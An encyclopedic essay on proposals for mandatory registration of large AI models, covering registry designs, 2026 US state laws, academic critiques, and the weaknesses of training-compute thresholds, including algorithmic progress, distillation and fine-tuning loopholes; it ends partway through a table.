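# Critiques of Mandatory Registration for Large AI Models

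## What mandatory registration of AI models would require

Proposals for mandatory registration would legally require the companies that build the largest AI systems to file specified facts about each model with a government office, such as who built it, how large it is, what data went into it, and what it can do. The companies would not need the office's approval. A database called the registry would hold the filings, and whether the public could read it would depend on the design. Supporters want visibility, meaning that the government should know who is building which models, how, and with what capabilities.

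A model here is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) that a computer adjusts during training until the network performs some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A compute threshold is the total, say 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. An open-weight model has trained parameters that other people can download, run and modify. Its developer may still keep the training data and code private, so many writers avoid calling such models "open source".

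*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats registration as one of four main proposals for regulating AI in the United States, along with disclosure, licensing and auditing. Registration is easy to confuse with the other three. It means filing details with the government, as a car owner does with the motor vehicle department, without an official deciding whether the owner deserves a car. Licensing requires approval first, as when a driver must pass an examiner's test before driving legally. Disclosure is a duty to inform the public or the user, as a food company does with a nutrition label. Auditing means having someone check, as an outside accountant does when reviewing a company's books for accuracy.

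In practice, registration can overlap with licensing and disclosure. American makers of medical devices must register with the Food and Drug Administration and list their products, and the agency also reviews riskier devices before they can be sold. A registry that publishes its filings is also a form of disclosure. If an official can reject a complete and honest filing, the scheme is a form of licensing, even if the statute calls it registration.

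### The registry proposals of 2023, 2024 and 2026

The later registration proposals derive from *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece. Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They complained that governments knew only what the companies had chosen to tell them about the leading models, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

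Under the proposal, each government would set a threshold for size and capability slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Developers of models over that threshold would confidentially tell the registry each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and data files themselves. The law would also forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model of that size or use its services, and this ban would be the main means of enforcement. A bank that wanted to build a customer service tool on a new model, for example, would ask the developer for proof of registration, because the bank would be breaking the law if the model were unregistered. Deceptive or inadequate filings would bring substantial penalties, including at least de-registration, which would make the model illegal to deploy or use.

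Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their scheme with the draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have put model details in a public database and attached other requirements. Their scheme kept trade secrets private and added no further duties for the time being. They suggested housing the office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and thought existing export control law might let the government start without new legislation. They also expected registration to separate honest developers, who would comply with so light a duty, from evaders, who would deserve a closer look from law enforcement. This seems the weakest part of the case, because a developer who evades a registry does not appear in it. Officials would have to learn of the model some other way, most likely from a customer who had asked for proof of registration and not received it.

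The commentary is short and leaves most of the design open. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) filled it in fourteen months later. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the work, so the report is best read as the same group's more detailed proposal, not as independent support. It says officials would use a registry for four purposes: to track the capabilities and risks of frontier models, to determine which models a given law covers and whether their developers comply, to write new rules for models with particular characteristics, and to build the technical expertise government needs to read the filings. A registry on its own offers only knowledge and trained staff, since the enforcement and rule-writing functions are useful only if there is another law to enforce or write.

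In 2021, China announced a registry for certain algorithms, whose providers must file basic data and a self-assessment within ten days of release. The EU's AI Act requires registration of systems in high-risk uses such as law enforcement. McKernon and colleagues judged that these existing schemes gave governments too little information about the capabilities, architecture, compute and security of frontier models.

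Ideally, they wrote, a registry would cover models according to measured risk. They thought the available tests of dangerous capabilities too immature for that in 2024 and fell back on quantities that track capability loosely. In their worked example, a developer must register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one);
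- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model has been shown to make harm in that field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattack, and self-improvement or self-replication by AI.

They chose the thresholds to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and cover the generation after it. The largest training dataset they knew of, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had about a sixth of the tokens that would trigger registration. They expected officials to keep revising all the thresholds.

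The filing has eleven headings. Some of the information is clerical, such as the company's legal name, its address and an emergency contact. Most is technical: the number of parameters, the compute used in training and afterwards, the amount, type and origin of the training data, a high-level description of the architecture, the hardware, the security around the model, and whether its weights are open. Developers would also describe in a few plain sentences what the model does, report the results of any evaluations they had run, and explain how they monitor the model after release. They would not have to run any particular evaluation, because McKernon and colleagues found none mature enough to mandate. This limits the burden on developers, but a filing would contain few results if the developer had done little testing.

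Developers would have to register a model before public deployment, rather than before training. Registering before training would give officials more warning, but developers could not yet say much about the model's capabilities, and many trained models are never released to the public. The proposal acknowledges that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals its weights or the developer loses control of it during testing. It favors government oversight of development itself in the long run, but treats this as too demanding for a first step.

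Registry entries are hard to keep current because a "model" is rarely a single system. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as eight related models and had grown to at least fifty by the time of the report. Under the report's proposal, a developer could therefore register a family of models and file in full only for the most capable member. A new version would need its own full filing if it exceeded the best earlier one by, for example, 20% in size, compute or data. Lesser versions would need only to be listed by name. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The report argues that quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department had just proposed in its own rule, would create constant pressure for little extra information, and that yearly reports would be too slow for the pace of the field.

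The main sanction is the duty on customers to check that a model is registered. A business would consult a public page that shows only whether a given model is registered, much as banks must verify who their clients are and American employers must verify that a new hire may work. McKernon and colleagues think prosecuting individual chatbot users would waste public money. For fines on developers, the secondary sanction, they prefer a percentage of annual turnover to a fixed sum, since developers range from small academic teams to some of the richest companies in the world. They name no percentage, but one law they take as a model is the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of global turnover.

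Hadfield (2026) returns to the idea in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, an article for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. She keeps the confidential filings, the buyer's duty to check and the absence of required tests, but is more explicit about the threshold's purpose. It marks the point where the state loses track of the technology, a problem she calls one of "legibility", and she does not claim that danger begins there. This weakens the complaint that size is a poor measure of risk, because size now only has to identify the models that officials know least about. It does not fully answer the complaint, because officials would know just as little about a smaller model with a new and surprising capability.

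The larger change is what she calls an "off-switch". If buyers must verify a model's registration, an official can halt most commercial use of the model by suspending that registration. The halt would be quick if software checks the status each time a customer's program calls the model. Her example is a filing in which one developer reveals a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet tested for. The ground for suspension in 2026 is the risk of the model itself, rather than a bad filing, which was the stated ground for de-registration in 2023. The office would therefore do more than keep records, although developers would still need no approval to launch.

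Hadfield also proposes a separate register for AI agents, systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and act on it, for instance by signing contracts or placing orders. It would serve a different purpose by identifying a person or company to sue when an agent cheats or injures someone, just as corporate registration supplies a name and address for legal papers.

### The law in December 2026

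The United States has no federal registry of AI models. A 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of models trained above 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025, and federal policy is now voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order lets companies give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. In September six companies signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The binding rules are state laws. California's, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 operations. According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*,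 it mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register through a state portal by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). They must also publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that takes effect in 2027 and closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It requires developers to publish safety frameworks but, as the law firm Akerman notes, does not on its face let the state rule on which models are good or bad. The American Enterprise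 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they share requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are mostly disclosure requirements. New York's portal makes Hadfield's statement that the country has no registration regime specific to AI out of date, but New York requires companies to register themselves, whereas she proposes that they register each frontier model.

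### The main academic critique

Guha and colleagues, eleven lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford, published their article in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same team, had already made the same argument in November 2023, four months after the first registry proposal. The article therefore disputes the 2023 commentary, and some of its points apply less strongly to the 2024 design.

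The paper applies three tests to each of the four regulatory tools. One is technical feasibility, meaning whether there are agreed engineering methods for doing what a rule demands. A law requiring reliable watermarks in AI-written text would fail this test, according to the paper, because experts dispute whether anyone can make them. For a registry, the problem is determining which models are covered. A criterion such as "capable of causing a catastrophe" is hard to apply because researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and a model's abilities can grow after release when users fine-tune it or connect it to other software. Compute is far easier to measure, but it may pick out the wrong models.

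Institutional feasibility depends on the government's capacity to check filings, conduct deep audits when claims can't be checked any other way, and pursue companies that never file. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. They also worry that registering even a small fraction of the more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, could overwhelm an office. That worry applies to a registry with broad criteria, but much less to the 2024 thresholds, which are so high that no model deployed before that year would have qualified.

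The last test is whether goals conflict, which can happen in two ways. First, a rule may miss the harm it is meant to prevent. In the paper's bioweapons example, registering language models does little good if a would-be attacker can find the same pointers on Wikipedia, as the paper's own comparison with ChatGPT suggested. That comparison is now several model generations old and is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, but it is still right to ask what a model adds to existing sources. Second, a rule may serve one goal at the expense of another. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from independent researchers and open developers, and a registry that burdened them could leave the government knowing less.

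Despite these criticisms, Guha and colleagues accept that registration is a suitable remedy when officials know too little about an industry. They also think it would help with incident reporting, because a registry gives each model a fixed identity, so officials can tell whether two reports concern the same model. They cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

Cuéllar is an author of both the 2023 proposal and this critique. That is less of a contradiction than it looks, since both texts start from the government's ignorance. They part over whether a registry would cure it at a tolerable cost, and the critique is much less sure. It touches in some form on all four of the main objections to registration:

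- The cost of filing would fall hardest on small companies and on developers who release their models openly.
- A compute threshold goes out of date, because better methods reach the same capability with less training compute.
- Officials would collect information that they lack the expertise or the legal power to act on.
- Once a registry exists, lawmakers can turn it into a licensing system more easily than they could build one from nothing.

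## Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Most registration proposals decide who must file mainly by training compute, partly because a developer can work it out from two numbers it already has. For a standard language model the usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backward through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP.

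Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to notify the European Commission. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that much compute, but well under half of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law and in the 2024 registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues.

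Officials can check the estimate of training compute against the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed some 200,000 chip-weeks at that speed, and more in practice, because chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data. There is no standard way to measure training compute, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little when the largest training runs grow about fourfold every year. They think it matters more to settle which stages of training count. The EU counts everything done to improve the model before release, including later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the later stages usually added about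 1% to the total and, except for one small robotics model, no more than about 14%.

A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations goes out of date as AI developers' budgets and methods change. As budgets grow, more models cross it each year, including many that are not near the frontier. Developers also find better methods, which let them reach a given capability while staying below the threshold.

### More models cross the threshold each year

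The most detailed forecast of how many models will be covered comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They fitted their forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. They first projected the total compute the world would use for AI, rather than extrapolating the model count directly. Historical data suggested that this total would grow 6.3-fold a year, and another analyst's projection suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold.

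They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided it among models using a fairly steady pattern in the data, in which models of a given size have together received about ten times as much compute as models a tenth of that size. They let the largest model's share of each year's training compute vary, mostly between 5% and 50%, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90% range in brackets.

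| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 23 that Kumar and Manning had forecast. By April 2025 it had found about 30, and at that pace the year would have ended close to the forecast's median of 45. It had found two models above 10^26 FLOP, so five more would have had to appear by December to match the median of seven. These counts are encouraging for the forecast, but they cover only its first months and are very little evidence of how accurate it will be for 2028. Kumar and Manning also report that their ranges contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test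 because they had fitted their forecasting model to data from those years.

Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the forecast probably undercounts models, though less so near the frontier. But the forecast also counts some models that EU and American rules wouldn't cover, because they will be available only in China.

By the end of 2028, a registration threshold of 10^26 FLOP would no longer single out frontier models. McKernon and colleagues chose that threshold to catch only the newest generation, but the forecast has three models above 10^28 FLOP by then. A developer just over the threshold would be filing for a model with a hundredth of the compute of the largest. This is a bigger problem than the registry's workload, which looks manageable. The medians imply about 34 new models during 2028, or one every eleven days, and an office with a few technical staff could read that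 many filings.

### The same capability takes less compute

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss models it once covered. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / r^t FLOP after t years. With r = 3, three years of progress divide the requirement by 27, to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then match a model that once had to be registered while staying below even the EU's threshold.

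Published estimates of r vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper about how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The table shows the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model at both ends of that range and at one value in between.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
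| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

One A100 chip could do the amount of computation in the last figure in less than three weeks. It seems very unlikely that anyone could reduce the compute needed to train a frontier model that much in three years, so the 60-fold rate probably describes a short burst of progress, or one kind of capability, and not a trend that holds for years. But even one year at that rate would leave a 10^26 threshold sixty times too high. Barnett concludes that the threshold must come down as methods improve. He thinks governing AI by compute would become infeasible if progress continued for long enough, for instance once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

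Several of the better-known estimates are near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the yearly reduction is about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it is threefold, looking only at open models and correcting for falling hardware prices.

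Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement in method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold over the period, while better model design cut it only 3.7-fold. A researcher who holds the data fixed would miss most of the gain. If the two effects multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is below the bottom of Barnett's range.

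The small scale of that experiment may explain the low figure. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help only in large training runs. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the network for each token reduces the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 FLOP but by three quarters at 10^25. A rate of progress measured on small models can therefore be too low for the frontier, and one measured at the frontier can be too high for a small laboratory trying to catch up. The second error matters more for a registry, because the developers who fall below a threshold are the ones with less compute.

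Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on whether they include improvements made after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite work finding that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Researchers will count those gains if they test finished products, but not if they look only at pretraining.

The newest evidence suggests the pace is also uneven. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about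 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This doesn't establish a sevenfold speedup in algorithmic progress, because loss falls both when a developer uses better methods and when it trains a bigger model, and the loss figures alone can't separate the two. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration came when OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of held-out text was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

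A compute threshold would have detected the improvement in OpenAI's models only to the extent that it came from bigger models rather than better methods. Either way, an official who had used the trend from 2022 to 2025 to plan future thresholds would have been badly wrong about 2026.

### Hooker's case against hard-coded thresholds

Sara Hooker made the fullest case against these rules before most of this evidence existed, while she led the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that builds language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for any number written into law to remain meaningful. She adds that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

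Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She attributes this to better training techniques and cleaner data, for example from removing duplicated text.

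These comparisons damage the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because they compare parameters, while training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as many tokens, and developers have moved toward training small models on far more text. In some of these comparisons, then, a well-trained small model beat a poorly trained large one while using similar or more compute. Her evidence on data quality doesn't have this problem, and Patel and Han's later experiment strongly supports it.

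Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. If so, nobody can know whether a threshold is in the right place. A threshold set too low would give officials more reports than they could handle, while one set too high would have little effect. She points out that no model in use in mid-2024 met the American threshold of 10^26, while known harms such as toxic text and the leaking of memorized private data occur in far smaller models. By April 2025, however, two models had passed 10^26. Her point about smaller models is correct, but it seems to be an argument for having other rules as well, since nobody proposes a frontier registry as the remedy for toxic text.

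Her uncertainty argument can also support registration. If researchers could predict what a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would be able to do, the government would have less need to ask developers about it. Heim and Koessler hold that regulators impose duties on the largest models because those models might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. This is a reasonable justification for a registry, though it would be a much weaker one for a ban.

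Hooker also objects that the laws define FLOP too loosely, so a developer can choose a counting method that keeps its model under the threshold. She recommends a clearer definition, a threshold that is adjusted automatically each year, and an index that combines several measures of a model instead of compute alone. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from her employer, Cohere, repeats much of this advice, but it draws on her essay and adds little independent support.

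### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They think training compute should decide only which models get a closer look, and that evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what, if anything, the developer must do. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They defend it because it is easy to calculate, a data center operator can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets, and it rises with the cost of training, so most small developers fall below the threshold.

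Some defenders of compute thresholds emphasize timing. A developer chooses the size of a model and its dataset before training starts, so it can estimate the compute in advance, but it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists. This is a strong argument for a rule that requires notice before training. It is weaker for the 2024 registry proposal, under which developers file before public deployment, when training is over and they could also report test results. McKernon and colleagues chose compute for that proposal because they distrusted those tests.

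Other defenses are similarly modest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, acknowledges that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but says that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which is about stopping developers from using loopholes to stay under a threshold, still calls the thresholds imprecise and treats them as a way of pre-selecting models. Even Hyperdimensional, a newsletter skeptical of AI regulation, says in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the thresholds were fine for getting the leading companies to talk to the federal government about their plans, but would probably be ineffective for any rule that imposes real costs.

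Registration is close to the use of compute thresholds that all of these writers accept. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in an unnecessary form. The EU's rule is more demanding, but a provider over the threshold can seek an exemption by trying to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

This defense works much better for models the threshold wrongly includes than for models it wrongly leaves out. A second round of tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it never reaches that round. Algorithmic progress produces this second kind of error. The AI Act tries to deal with it by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. But the Commission can use that power only on models it already knows about, and a registry is supposed to provide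 that knowledge.

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, and thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. OpenAI's figures count against this. By Mowshowitz's reading, they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. A threshold based only on pretraining compute would have given officials a poor measure of that progress. The EU's broader method of counting compute now looks better, even if it is harder to apply.

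### Revising the number

The obvious remedy is to let an agency change the threshold, and both early rules did so. The 2023 American executive order, since repealed, required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with developments such as algorithmic improvements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric as well as the number.

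An agency that can revise the threshold still has to decide whether to raise or lower it. To keep the threshold tied to a fixed level of capability, the agency would have to lower it as algorithms improve, from 10^26 to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over three years at the slowest rate in Barnett's range. This would bring in many more developers, including startups and universities. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold of 10^25 would cover 165 models at the end of 2028, compared with 81 at 10^26, and a threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 would cover even more. To cover only a short list of frontier models, the agency would have to raise the threshold, perhaps to 10^27, which 27 models would exceed by the end of 2028. But each year developers could use less compute to build equivalents of the models no longer covered. Revising the threshold more often would not resolve this conflict, which Heim and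 Koessler call a possible regulatory dilemma.

Ansari (2026) objects in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU AI Act's threshold is fixed while frontier training compute doubles about every six months, and that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it. He cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also exempt models like Llama 3.1 405B just as algorithmic progress is making them cheaper to reproduce.

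Regulators may also struggle to update the threshold quickly enough. An agency that wanted to keep it within a factor of two of the compute needed for a fixed capability would have to halve it about every eight months if that compute fell threefold a year, and about every two months if it fell sixtyfold. Heim and Koessler suggest a review at least every couple of months, which would be frequent enough for the faster rate. But a review is easier than a rule change, and regulators who must consult the public and defend each new number in court are unlikely to issue six a year. They would also need a reliable estimate of the current rate, and the experts' estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

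### A threshold tied to the largest model

The alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically. In a version described by Kumar and Manning, a regulator finds the largest model trained so far every three months. For the next three months, the rule covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90% range runs from about 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's compute would cover 6 to 8. An office could plan its staffing around numbers like these, which is an advantage over a fixed threshold.

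A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute becomes outdated as a measure of capability even faster than a fixed one does. Suppose the largest model uses 10^27 FLOP, so registration starts at 10^26. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, after three years it will use 6.4 × 10^28 FLOP and registration will start at 6.4 × 10^27. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, matching the original 10^26 model will by then take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 1/1,700 of the compute that triggers registration, compared with 1/27 under a fixed threshold.

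Whether this is a serious fault depends on why the government wants the registry. Hadfield's 2026 article presents the threshold as the point where the state loses track of the technology. A moving threshold suits that purpose, because officials will already have seen what older models can do. It works poorly for tracking who can build a model with a known dangerous capability, such as help with a cyberattack. The fiftieth developer to build such a model would not have to file, even though the capability would be as dangerous as it was when the first developer built it.

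Publishing the threshold would also reveal confidential information. The office would have to publish it because developers need to know it before they plan a training run. But anyone could multiply the published figure by ten and learn the compute of the largest model, which is one of the facts that McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to keep secret. The office could round the number or delay its release, but this would make the published threshold less accurate. A single company could also exempt its rivals by training one unusually large model.

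Hooker's self-adjusting threshold uses a percentile of all the models released that year, so it doesn't depend on one company. However, the number of models it covers depends heavily on which models the office counts. The top 1% of the 120,000 models that Guha and colleagues mention would be 1,200, far more than any of the forecasts above, and many more small releases would raise that number without any change at the frontier.

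Combining a fixed and a moving threshold doesn't help much either. Once the largest model's compute is more than ten times the fixed threshold, the moving threshold is always higher. A rule that covers models exceeding either threshold is then the same as the fixed rule, and a rule that covers only models exceeding both is the same as the moving one.

Some researchers would rather use a measure other than raw compute. "Effective compute" multiplies actual compute by an estimate of how much methods have improved since some reference model, so in principle it stays tied to capability. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because there is no agreed way to calculate it and an outsider would need the company's research secrets to check the result. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 as a basis for shared safety limits,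 is easier to measure and also reflects better methods. But companies use different datasets and split text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He warned that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. Regulators could still ask companies to report loss when they register, which would help officials follow each company's progress from model to model, even if registration continued to depend on compute.

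## Powerful models that a registration rule can miss

Even if officials updated a compute threshold every week, some capable models would go unregistered. The threshold counts training compute, but a developer can also get capability from another model or from extra computation after training. Other models go unregistered because it is hard to say what counts as a separate model, or because the company never releases them.

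### Capability that training compute leaves out

Pistillo and Villalobos collected many of the available estimates of compute savings in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The figures are rough because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure those savings, mostly on models that were small even in 2024.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, carefully chosen dataset. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Registering every fine-tuned model would be impractical, since Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could stop training just below the threshold, then continue and call it fine-tuning.

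They would count fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The number comes from the noise in test results. They put the standard deviation of a model's loss at about 1%, so an improvement of 2% is the smallest that is unlikely to be chance. On the scaling law they use, a 2% improvement takes

(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) = 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up.

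This rule seems too generous. It identifies the smallest detectable change in loss, which is a poor guide to danger, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. The rule also leaves a small gap, because a developer could train with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune with another 1.3 × 10^25, and pass 10^26 in total without having to count the second amount. Adding all the compute together is simpler. The EU appears to do so, and so does the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

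Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on answers from a large "teacher" model, is harder to deal with. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. With a related technique for agents that learn by trial and error, the student matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps and eventually outperformed it by 42%. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reusing a model in these ways can cut training compute up to tenfold.

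That figure looks high for language models. Several of their examples show that the student is smaller or cheaper than the teacher, but not that it is equally capable. In the only direct comparison of language models they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

One remedy is to count the teacher's compute as well, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of the stronger model that had helped to train it. But they would exempt models and datasets that a developer downloads for free from someone else, because their history is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them anyway. If a developer trained a student on somebody else's open-weight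 model, the teacher's compute would therefore still go uncounted. To stop developers from using this exemption for their own models and datasets, they would count anything the developer itself had released recently, for example in the previous six months.

In model expansion, a developer starts a large model from the parameters of a smaller one, so that part of the network is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20% to 76% of training compute. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the best result they cite for a language model is about 60%.

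A developer can also improve a model's results without changing it by using more inference compute, the computation used when the trained model runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. In one coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most tasks the gains level off once extra inference compute has replaced a hundredfold increase in training compute, but continue much further in math and coding. The table applies their estimates to a model that would normally take 10^26 FLOP to train.

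| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Training compute still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
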